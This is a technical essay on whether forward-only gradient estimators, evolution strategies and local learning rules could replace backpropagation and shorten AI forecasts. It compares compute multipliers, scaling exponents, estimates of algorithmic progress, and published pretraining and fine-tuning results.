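Reinforcement learning lowers this ceiling because the model has to generate attempts to be scored, and generating text already takes only forward passes. If half of the training compute went to generating attempts, removing the backward sweep from the other half would reduce the total by a third, and the ceiling would again be 1.5. Developers have been moving compute toward this kind of training, so the share of compute that more efficient gradients could save is probably shrinking.

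Anyone who expects a new method to move the dates by years therefore has to expect it to learn more from each token, or from each step. To reach k = 10 with one forward pass, a method must learn from 30% of the tokens what backpropagation learns from all of them. For k = 1,000 it must make do with 0.3%. (A method could also get the same performance from a smaller network, or run on hardware that makes forward passes much cheaper. The formula leaves out both.)

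### A better exponent

A one-off multiplier shifts the scaling curve sideways. A method could instead make the curve steeper, and the gain then grows with compute.

Take two methods that reach the same loss today, one with a scaling exponent of 0.05 and the other with 0.06, and suppose developers will eventually use 10,000 times as much effective compute. The old method's loss will fall to 10^(−0.05 × 4), or 63% of its present value. The new method gets to 63% with only 10^(0.2 / 0.06), or about 2,150 times today's compute. That is a multiplier of 4.6. At g = 15 the old method takes 3.4 years to get there and the new one 2.8, so the better exponent saves about seven months. (Both figures leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove.)

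With the full 10,000-fold increase, the new method's loss would fall to 58%. The old method would need 6.3 times as much compute to reach that loss, so the multiplier is 4.6 or 6.3, depending on which loss we hold fixed.

The saving in time follows a simpler rule. If the methods are equal today, the new wait is the old wait multiplied by the ratio of the exponents:

new wait = t* × (old exponent / new exponent).

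Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 shortens the wait for a milestone by a sixth, whatever the growth rate. That saves four months on a milestone two years away and twenty months on one ten years away. A better exponent therefore matters mostly for distant milestones, whereas a one-off multiplier saves the same amount of time on near and distant ones.

New methods rarely start out as efficient as the old ones, though. Suppose the method with the better exponent currently needs ten times as much compute as the old one. It catches up so slowly that the old method's compute must grow by a factor of 10⁶ before the two are equal, which takes five years at g = 15. If it needs only three times as much compute at the start, the factor is 3⁶ = 729 and the wait is about two and a half years. A method like this could be better in the long run and still make almost no difference to the date of a milestone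 expected in three years.

### Counting the same gain twice

The calculation so far counts the new method's gain on top of the 3× a year from better algorithms, which may be a mistake. The 3× is an average over a period in which researchers replaced LSTMs with transformers and plain gradient descent with Adam, among many other changes. Extending it into the future assumes that changes of a similar size will keep arriving. A new training method could be one of those changes, in which case it would keep the trend going and the forecast date wouldn't move.

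How much this matters depends on whether past progress came from steady, small improvements or a few large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of network on the same web text: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with several 2017-era components, and an LSTM. The networks were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each design. The researchers then subtracted the estimated lowest achievable loss and fitted a scaling law to the best result at each level of compute.

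The LSTM's exponent was 0.067 and the modern transformer's was 0.093. At those exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4, which is why its lead rose from about 8× to 29× at the harder loss target. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, so five years of refinements to the transformer had moved the curve sideways but hardly changed its slope.

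The switch from plain gradient descent (SGD) to Adam was the change most like a new training method. It gave a roughly constant gain of less than 2×, worth at most three months at g = 15. The comparison is imperfect because SGD was difficult to tune. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 examples, and they cite work in which the right settings almost closed the gap with Adam. Both optimizers get their gradient from backpropagation, so the result is weak evidence about methods that compute the gradient another way or don't use one.

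Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, around 10²² FLOP. They estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012:

- 352× came from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.
- 3.7× came from a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that popularized it.
- 2.6× came from everything else they included.

A 3,360× gain over eleven years averages about 2.1× a year. Without the transformer, the total gain is 9.5×, or 1.23× a year. A forecaster who extrapolates 2.1× a year is in effect assuming another change as large as the transformer every eleven years.

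Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 5× a year. If algorithms improve 2.1× a year, the milestone is 5.9 years away. At 1.23× a year, it is 7.6 years away, and a new method would need a multiplier of 23 to bring it back to 5.9. A multiplier of 100 would bring it to 5.1 years, ten months sooner than on the original 2.1× trend. The simple formula gives a saving of almost two years.

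The split is crude. Much of the 352× didn't arrive in 2017 but built up as budgets grew and the transformer's lead widened. The total is also very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the LSTM's measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to nearly 36,000×. Ho thinks the argument has real weight but calls the extrapolation heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. (He was discussing an earlier version of the results, which had a total above 20,000×.)

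A widening lead can also easily be mistaken for algorithmic progress. If developers kept training the same kind of transformer with more compute each year and never improved it, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise every year. Gundlach and colleagues work through such a case with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because they treat the gain from this design as a constant 2×.

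Forecasters can measure effective compute in LSTM equivalents as long as they do so throughout. But treating the 5× compute growth and the 3× algorithmic progress as independent is a mistake, because part of the 3× may exist only because of the 5×. If so, measured algorithmic progress would slow when compute growth slowed. That makes the lower rows of the table above, where both are slow, more plausible than they might look. A new method is worth the most in those rows.

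Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that an improvement whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to find as budgets rise. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin that year, and the whole gain would have arrived at once instead of over several years. A method found late could therefore produce a larger jump than the historical record seems to allow. Forethought also doubts that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs is constant, and cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰.

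### How fast do algorithms improve?

The published estimates that Ho surveys put algorithmic progress at a several-fold gain per year, but their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300×. Some of this spread is noise, because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long. But the estimates also measure different things, and only some of those things belong in g.

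The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study led by Ho, which used several hundred published language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss fell between 2012 and 2023. The study assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

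Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), gets 1.6× from a much more controlled source, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants in this public competition try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The text and model size stay the same, so the gains come from the architecture, the optimizer and the software. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell about 30-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the records of early 2026. Nearly all the savings during the competition itself came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster.

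The 1.6× rate is probably too low for a frontier laboratory because it leaves out better data and any advantage that appears only at larger scales. When Gundlach added a rough allowance of 10× for better data and better use of it, the rate rose to 2.2×. But 1.6× could also be too high, because some of the winning tricks work only on small models and contestants have had years to tune their entries to a single target.

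MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast other developers catch up. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it estimates how quickly the least compute anyone had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a factor of about 60 a year using a weighted average of the trends, and by a factor of 16 using the median. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

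Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a better one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A laboratory trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to copy. The 60× figure is useful for predicting how soon an existing capability will take little compute to reproduce, but a forecaster who put it into g would greatly overestimate how fast the frontier will move.

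Ho's own estimate of 10× a year lies between these. It measures capabilities rather than loss on a fixed text, and it includes gains from better data and *post-training*, the stage after the model has learned from general text. Progress does seem faster when measured by benchmarks than by loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found efficiency gains somewhat above earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. But Ho finds his own number hard to explain. The models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year efficiency would have risen about a millionfold, and their algorithms don't look different enough to account for that.

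The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects the value of a new method less than one might expect. In the last column below, compute still grows at 5× a year and only the rate for algorithms varies.

| Estimate | Rate a year | What it measures | Saved by a 10× method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6× | Compute to reach a fixed loss, with data and model size fixed | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Gains since 2012, extrapolated from small experiments | 12 months |
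| Gundlach, with data | 2.2× | The speedrun plus a rough allowance for data | 12 months |
| The 2024 study led by Ho | 3× | Compute to reach a given loss, across published models | 10 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | Compute to reach a given capability, with data and post-training | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60× | Compute to match a score that others have already reached | 5 months |

Even if we include the 60× figure, which doesn't belong there, the estimate stays between five and thirteen months. A forecaster can be quite unsure about algorithmic progress and still be fairly confident that a tenfold gain is worth about a year or less, as long as compute keeps growing at anything like its recent pace.

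### What is in the total?

The rate matters more for the problem of double counting, because it determines how much progress a new method would have to replace. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that very little of the total comes from better learning algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he starts from three figures that seem to agree. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months. Amodei's guess of 4× a year implies halving every 6 months, and the figure of 3× a year in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) implies halving about every 7½. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. The last figure measures the falling cost of running a model, rather than training one, at a given level of performance, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of that fall to distillation.

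He attributes Epoch AI's figure to the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. If that lead were ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, measured progress would be about 40% a year even if no one had a new idea in those seven years.

Amodei's figure puzzles Byrnes more. Over seven years, 4× a year would compound to about 16,000×, and even a more cautious reading gives 3,000×. He suspects that some of this is really hardware growth. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster runs less efficiently. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× gain from algorithms, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would count that gain twice.

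Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or around 30% a year. This category includes architectures and optimizers, and would include a replacement for backpropagation. He puts data, techniques for handling long texts, hardware-specific engineering and reinforcement learning into separate categories. He thinks several of these matter a great deal, but they don't improve how efficiently a network learns from a given text.

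As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and engineering for 2.5. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

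Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model, and the replies to his essay changed some of his numbers. His first version estimated the core gains beyond the transformer and Chinchilla scaling at 3× to 5×. One commenter listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter thought was worth about 2× alone. Byrnes raised his estimate to 10×. One of the paper's authors replied that the study was meant to explain Epoch AI's figure, which covers progress only up to 2023, and that most of the listed techniques came later.

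The same commenter pointed out that utilization in large training runs stayed at about 30% to 55% from 2019 to 2025, which supports Byrnes's view that engineering gains can't compound forever. One reader disagreed with Byrnes's categories and thought reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. Another wasn't sure that the 2024 study had made the mistake Byrnes describes, because its data include models of similar compute from different years. If later models were no better at the same compute, the method should in principle find no progress, but compute and dates rise together so closely that the data can hardly separate their effects.

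Ho accepts much of the criticism of his estimate. He thinks that better data and the widening lead of a few old ideas explain most of what he measured, though he isn't convinced that the numbers add up. He notes that capabilities improved a lot in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute. The widening lead can't explain that improvement, so he attributes it to data.

If this is roughly right, double counting is a smaller problem for a replacement for backpropagation than the headline rates suggest. A tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at 3× a year, so a forecaster might reasonably assume that the trend already includes it. At Byrnes's 30% a year, the same gain equals almost nine years of progress in core learning algorithms. A forecaster extrapolating that trend would not have expected it, so nearly all of it would be new. However,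 a very different method might have to give up some of the improvements developed for backpropagation. If it lost the whole 10× that Byrnes allows for, it would need a tenfold advantage to match backpropagation.

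## Can forward passes alone replace backpropagation?

Gradient estimators are the closest alternative to backpropagation because they drop only the backward sweep. They can fine-tune language models with tens of billions of parameters, but training a model from scratch is much harder. One prominent attempt used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. Most of the difficulty comes from noise, since a forward pass yields one number while the gradient of a large model contains billions.

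### Three ways to estimate a gradient

*Finite differences* measure a slope by changing the weights slightly and running the network again. Since changing one weight at a time is impractical, the usual version changes all of them at once in a random direction z:

ĝ = z × [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε.

Here w is the list of all the weights, L is the loss and ε is a small number. The fraction is the slope of the loss along z, and multiplying it by z gives an estimate of the slope for each weight.

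In the four-weight network from the worked example, the direction +1 for every weight gave an estimate of −7 for each. A second direction, (+1, −1, −1, −1), has a slope of −5 and gives the estimates (−5, 5, 5, 5). The average of the two sets of estimates is (−6, −1, −1, −1), while the true gradient is (−6, 2, −1, −2). Averaging only two directions rarely gets this close to the true gradient, but the example shows how the errors cancel.

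Researchers call this *zeroth-order* optimization because it uses only loss values, not derivatives. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which applied it to fine-tuning large language models. According to Panchal and colleagues, MeZO used 12 times less memory than plain backpropagation and came within 5% of its accuracy.

*Forward-mode differentiation* finds the same slope exactly, with no ε to choose. Alongside each value in the forward pass, the computer carries a second number, the rate at which that value changes as the weights move along z. With the direction +1 in the worked example, both hidden units rise at a rate of 2. The first hidden unit contributes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 to the output's rate of change, and the second contributes −1 × 2 + 2 = 0. Multiplying the total by the output error of −1 gives −7, the rate at which the loss changes. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications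 instead of one, and every operation in the network must have a usable slope. The result is still the slope along one random direction, so the choice of direction adds the same noise as before.

*Evolution strategies* start from a population of perturbed copies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) use a simple version in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They add random noise to all the weights to make a copy, score the copy on the task, and repeat this for N copies. They rescale the scores to have an average of zero, then update the weights:

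w ← w + α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢzᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the rescaled score of copy i, zᵢ is its noise and α sets the step size. The weights move towards the copies that scored above average and away from the rest. A score can be a simple pass or fail, because the method never needs its slope. The copies can also run on separate machines that exchange only their scores, since each machine can regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed.

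When the copies come in mirrored pairs, w + σz and w − σz, and the score is the negative of the loss, this is the finite-difference method averaged over many directions, with the noise scale σ in place of ε.

### How noisy are the estimates?

The slope along a random direction mixes the derivatives of all the weights. Suppose z consists of random signs. The estimate for one weight is then its own derivative plus the derivatives of all the other weights, each with a random sign. On average the squared error for that weight equals the sum of the other squared derivatives, which in a large network is nearly the whole squared length of the gradient. Adding this up over d weights gives d − 1 times the squared length. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, prove this result and show that averaging over N directions divides it by N. (For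 the four-weight network the predicted ratio is 3, and the first direction above happens to give 3.2.)

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the equivalent for Gaussian noise on an m × n weight matrix, assuming the loss is linear over the small range that the copies explore:

expected squared error / squared length of the gradient = (mn + 1) / N.

The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B has hundreds of weight matrices, and a single 4096 × 4096 matrix in it has 16.8 million weights. Estimating the gradient for that one matrix from one random direction typically gives an error about 4,096 times as long as the gradient. With a million directions, the error is still about four times as long. Making it as short as the gradient takes 16.8 million directions, or 33.6 million forward passes at two per direction. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient on the same data with about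 as much compute as three forward passes.

A noisy estimate can still be useful because it is right on average and the noise partly cancels over many steps, but the steps have to be very small. In Panchal and colleagues' convergence bounds, the largest safe step shrinks by a factor of about 1 + (d + 1)/N. Doubling N, the number of directions, allows steps almost twice as long, so the total number of forward passes stays roughly the same until N approaches d.

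The disadvantage therefore grows with the size of the model. Chaubard and colleagues point out that keeping the noise constant requires a number of directions proportional to the number of parameters, and each forward pass also takes proportionally more compute. The compute per step then grows with the square of the model's size. A model 1,000 times larger would need a million times more compute per step, compared with a thousand times more for backpropagation on the same amount of data. This should discourage forecasters who hope for a better scaling exponent.

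In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have explored these methods too little to dismiss them. They accept that the noise grows with the number of weights, d, but attribute this to perturbing every weight independently. Their main proposal is to perturb the weights only within a subspace of r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d, so that the noise depends on r instead. The method then recovers only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. This should work well when a few directions contain most of the useful changes, which seems more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training from scratch with these methods has mostly used small architectures.

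### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies also run inefficiently on ordinary hardware. Each copy of a 4096 × 4096 matrix needs its own 16.8 million random numbers, and a GPU spends far longer fetching them from memory than calculating with them. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, address this with a method they call EGGROLL. They build the noise for each matrix from two random vectors, a and b, which takes 8,192 numbers. Their product abᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix, and for an input x

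(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx).

Most of the computation uses the same weights W for every copy, so the GPU can process the whole population in one efficient multiplication and then add a correction for each copy that takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report up to 91% of the throughput of ordinary inference, and more than 100 times the speed of conventional evolution strategies with large populations. They timed this on a single linear layer with the noise generated in advance, so 91% is close to a best case.

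Kaya and Hashemi show that restricting the noise to rank one barely worsens the estimates for wide matrices. The restriction adds 2(m + n + 1) to the mn + 1 in the formula, an increase of 0.098% for the 4096 × 4096 matrix. EGGROLL thus makes each forward pass much more efficient while leaving the number of passes almost unchanged.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the method is a form of gradient descent when the noise is small enough. In d dimensions, a random noise vector has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network grows, that length goes to zero and the loss becomes nearly a straight slope across the region the copies explore, so the expected update converges to the ordinary gradient. With somewhat larger noise, the update includes extra terms from the curvature of the loss, and with even larger noise it can diverge.

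Kaya and Hashemi compared EGGROLL's estimate of the gradient with the gradient from backpropagation on small blocks of a language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Averaged over 8,192 directions, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the backpropagation gradient, where 1 means the same direction. They also constructed a function on which large rank-one noise pushes the weights away from an optimum, so the equivalence depends on the noise being small.

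The theorem describes the average over infinitely many copies and doesn't reduce the number of copies a developer needs. It also makes a large gain in learning per token less likely, because an update that approximates the gradient has no obvious way to extract more from a batch of text than the exact gradient would.

### Training from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL by pretraining an unusual recurrent network, which read text one character at a time and carried a memory forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers. It had no separate activation functions and relied instead on clipping numbers that overflowed the 8-bit range. Plain backpropagation can't easily train such a network because the rounding has no usable slope.

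The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text with the model's predictions. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same data batch size, reached 3.58. Lower is better, so the forward-only method won. The conditions matter a great deal, though:

- Both networks had 6 layers of width 256. By the formula in the paper, the integer model had about 4.9 million parameters.
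- The transformer used plain gradient descent rather than Adam.
- EGGROLL used a population of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 copies.
- It needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

The networks also differed in architecture and number format, so the result doesn't isolate the training method. As a compute multiplier, the result is a loss of about 180×, slightly offset by the better score. With effective compute growing 15× a year, a laboratory would take about 23 months to make up that loss. Sarkar and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a way to use extra compute when data is limited, which is a separate issue of data efficiency.

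The large population was essential. A population of 2, similar to MeZO's setup, did much worse on the same data, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that two-point methods are unsuitable for pretraining. By the formula above, even the full population of 524,288 mirrored pairs gives a gradient estimate whose squared error is roughly nine times the gradient's squared length. Larger populations also needed more data per step. With only four sequences per batch, a million copies did almost no better than 262,144.

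Later and larger efforts haven't clearly closed the gap. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (Chaubard and Kochenderfer, 2025), which predates EGGROLL, makes the most ambitious claim. It reports that random-direction estimates trained recurrent networks at rates matching backpropagation or beating it by up to 19 times. But recurrent networks are a favourable case, because backpropagation has to carry the error back through every step of the text and store the values for all of them, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. The forward-only method avoids that storage but needs more forward passes per training step.

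The same two researchers returned to the problem with Christopher Ré in the September 2026 paper on model sharding. They used about 80,000 GPU-hours in total, yet their models had only about 8.4 million parameters. They reduced the noise by dividing the network into separate "experts". Each expert trains on its own cluster of texts with its own loss, so perturbing one doesn't disturb the estimates for another.

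With about 150 GPU-hours, a model of two experts reached roughly 2.5 bits per byte. Undivided models of the same size reached 2.9 to 3.0, and the team's own version of EGGROLL reached 3.2. The team used a different dataset from Sarkar and colleagues, so these figures aren't comparable with the 3.40. The main comparison is with other forward-only methods, so it shows progress among these methods but doesn't show how far they are behind backpropagation.

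Dividing the model further reduced the noise but was a poor use of training compute. With 256 experts, the measured noise was 118 times lower than in the undivided model. The 256-expert model eventually scored slightly better than one with eight experts, but it used 60 times as much training compute. Each expert was tiny and could not learn from the other experts' texts.

Chaubard and colleagues also mention KronZO, a 2026 method that Allaire and colleagues used to pretrain GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. GPT-2 Small is much larger than the integer model, but it is the smallest version of a model from 2019.

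### Fine-tuning

Forward-only methods have a better chance of replacing backpropagation in fine-tuning, because the model is already trained. The formula for the noise counts every weight equally, but noise in a direction that hardly affects the loss does little harm. Malladi and colleagues argue that MeZO works because the loss of a well-pretrained model curves noticeably in relatively few directions, so the problem behaves as if it had far fewer dimensions. A randomly initialized network may not have this property, and it needs much more training.

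Developers can also reduce the dimensions directly by training *low-rank adapters*, which are small matrices added to frozen weights. A rank-one adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes the squared error about 2,000 times smaller for the same number of directions.

Panchal and colleagues ran their comparison mostly in this favourable setting, with rank-one adapters by default. They tested 16 methods, including backpropagation with activation checkpointing, on models with 110 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first three columns show accuracy on news classification, yes-or-no questions and school mathematics, and the last two columns are also for the news task.

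| Method | AG News | BoolQ | GSM8K | Memory | Compute until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.5% | 51.6% | 27.3% | – | – |
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 94.2% | 88.3% | 54.3% | 11.7 GB | 1× |
| Finite differences, 1 direction | 73.6% | 57.1% | 36.3% | 6.0 GB | 3.8× |
| Finite differences, 10 directions | 86.7% | 60.0% | 35.8% | 6.0 GB | 37× |
| Forward mode, 1 direction | 80.5% | 60.7% | 37.7% | 12.2 GB | 3.2× |
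| Forward mode, 10 directions | 86.2% | 64.4% | 40.5% | 12.2 GB | 64× |

Across all the tasks, backpropagation was up to 31.1 percentage points more accurate than the basic forward-only methods. A step with finite differences used about two thirds as much compute as a step with backpropagation, but the model needed 8,700 steps instead of 1,500. Testing ten directions per step improved accuracy on most tasks but used roughly ten times as much compute or more.

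Panchal and colleagues describe the memory use of backpropagation with checkpointing as comparable to that of the forward-only methods. That is fair for forward mode, but checkpointing used 1.6 to 1.9 times as much memory as finite differences, and someone with a small GPU might accept lower accuracy to fit the model at all. Panchal and colleagues also found that Adam made the forward-only methods less stable. A rare, very large slope stays in Adam's running averages for many steps, which enlarges the updates and can lead to more large slopes. Plain gradient descent avoided this.

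Poor software doesn't seem to explain the results. Custom forward-mode code made each step faster for a network with about 25,000 parameters, but the validation error was still 95 times that of backpropagation.

Tuning might help more than better code. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026), Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré took fewer steps but tried many more directions in each, and beat MeZO with less compute. They estimate that training the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B takes about 600 GB of memory with backpropagation and Adam, but 60 GB with forward passes alone. They acknowledge that such methods have converged more slowly than backpropagation.

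### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

The best results from using forward passes alone come from training on rewards. Backpropagation has less of an advantage there because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single pass or fail for all of them. The usual methods estimate how much each token contributed to the result, and this estimate is noisy. An evolution strategy changes the weights once and scores the whole answer, so it doesn't need that estimate.

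Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning methods were PPO, which is standard, and GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The evolution strategy produced higher accuracy than both on all seven models. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. It raised Qwen-2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for reinforcement learning. On the smallest Llama model, the lead was only about two percentage points.

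Qiu and colleagues used just 30 copies of the model per step. This was surprising because earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more on models with a few million parameters. The result fits the idea that a pretrained model has a low effective dimension, at least for a task like Countdown. But Countdown is a narrow puzzle, and some of the evolution strategy's lead may reflect how poorly reinforcement learning did on it. The team found PPO and GRPO very sensitive to their settings and ran a small search for each model, while the evolution strategy used the same settings throughout.

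On broader mathematics, the methods look about equal. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base with EGGROLL and compared it with published results from a similar reinforcement learning run. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 28.0% to 41.4% with both methods. EGGROLL was well ahead on two of the benchmarks and well behind on another.

EGGROLL tests every direction twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi then improved it with a simple change, called LOO-ROLL, which tests each direction once and compares the score with the average score of the other copies. In the same training time, this raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 71.2% to 79.1% on GSM8K and from 44.7% to 52.8% on the harder MATH-500. There was a significant gain in 11 of 14 settings and a significant loss in none.

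The gains came from making more updates in the same time. When Kaya and Hashemi instead spent the saved computation on twice as many directions per step, the squared error of the estimate halved, but accuracy didn't clearly change in 13 of the 14 settings. So in this kind of training, noise doesn't seem to be the main limit, which is very different from pretraining. The gains are all relative to EGGROLL, so they don't show that the method now beats reinforcement learning.

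An evolution strategy could also save compute, because it only has to generate attempts and score them. If those two steps take half the compute in reinforcement learning, and the strategy learns as much from each attempt, it doubles the efficiency of that stage. Even if reinforcement learning took all of a laboratory's training compute, this doubling would save about three months at a growth rate of 15× a year. A larger saving would require learning more from each attempt, which seemed to happen on Countdown but not on the broader benchmarks.

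### Does the model forget?

Noise could still do damage that a benchmark for the new task doesn't detect. With 30 random directions and 7 billion weights, the formula implies an update about 15,000 times as long as its useful part, so nearly all of the movement is irrelevant to the task. Training could gradually erode the model's other abilities if they depend on those weights.

Abdi and colleagues reported this kind of forgetting at the ACL conference in 2026. They found that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on the target tasks but lost more of the model's earlier abilities. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) cites a more favourable study from August, in which Ba, Zheng and colleagues report that evolution strategies give broader reasoning coverage than GRPO. Coverage usually means the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning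 can raise accuracy on the first attempt while making the attempts more alike, which limits coverage.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could solve a wider range of mathematics problems and still get worse at something unrelated. The choice of reward may also explain part of the difference in coverage. When Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter model for getting at least one of four attempts right, its answers became more varied. When they rewarded single attempts, the same strategy made the model converge on one answer.

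A useful test would train models with populations of different sizes and measure both coverage and unrelated abilities in each model. If noise causes the forgetting, larger populations should reduce it at the same step size and number of updates. They would also need more compute, which would offset some of the compute saved by skipping the backward pass.

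## Do local learning rules scale?

Local learning rules have not matched backpropagation on language models. In the two studies that used them to train models of several sizes, they fell further behind as the models grew. Local rules avoid the noise of gradient estimators by giving every layer a full list of error signals, but these signals are often systematically wrong, which averaging can't fix.

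### How each rule sends its signal

Backpropagation computes the error at layer l from the error at the layer above:

dₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ dₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ).

Wₗ₊₁ᵀ applies the weights of the layer above in reverse, f′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit in layer l, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The layer's weights then change by −η dₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ, where hₗ₋₁ is the activity of the layer below and η is the step size.

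*Feedback alignment*, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the reversed weights with a fixed random matrix Bₗ. The error still travels down one layer at a time, so the layers still have to wait for each other. *Direct feedback alignment* (DFA), which Nøkland proposed the same year, removes the wait by sending the output error e straight to every layer:

dₗ = (Bₗ e) ⊙ f′(aₗ).

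In the worked example, the hidden errors from DFA, −0.5 and −0.8, are at an angle of about 76 degrees to the backpropagation errors of −3 and 1. A small enough step lowers the loss whenever this angle is below 90 degrees, so even this poor signal helps. The angle tends to shrink during training because the updates push the hidden activity in directions set by the random matrix, and the weights above, which learn from that activity, pick up some of the matrix's pattern.

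*Target propagation* gives each layer a target for its activity instead of an error. Starting from the top layer, a learned, approximate inverse of each layer turns the target for its output into a target for its input. The basic method doesn't compute a gradient, though some later versions train the inverses to reproduce the signal from backpropagation.

Predictive coding lets the network settle before it learns. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, define an energy that adds up the mismatches between each layer's activity zₗ and the prediction from the layer below:

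F = ½ Σ ‖zₗ − f(Wₗ zₗ₋₁)‖².

The algorithm fixes the input and the correct output, adjusts the activities in between until the energy stops falling, and then updates the weights to lower the energy further. Each adjustment uses information only from neighbouring layers.

In the worked example, this comes close to backpropagation. With the output fixed at its target of 2, the first hidden unit settles at 1.27 instead of 1, and the second at 1.91 instead of 2. The mismatches are 0.27 and −0.09, which are the backpropagation errors of −3 and 1 divided by −11. The divisor is negative because a mismatch points the way the activity should move. The first layer's weights move in exactly the direction of gradient descent, but only an eleventh as far. The output weights move in a slightly different direction because their update uses the settled activities.

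Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle twice, once freely and once with a small nudge that pulls the output towards the correct answer. The difference between the two settled states gives the weight update. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* that the method can approximate the gradient to any desired accuracy.

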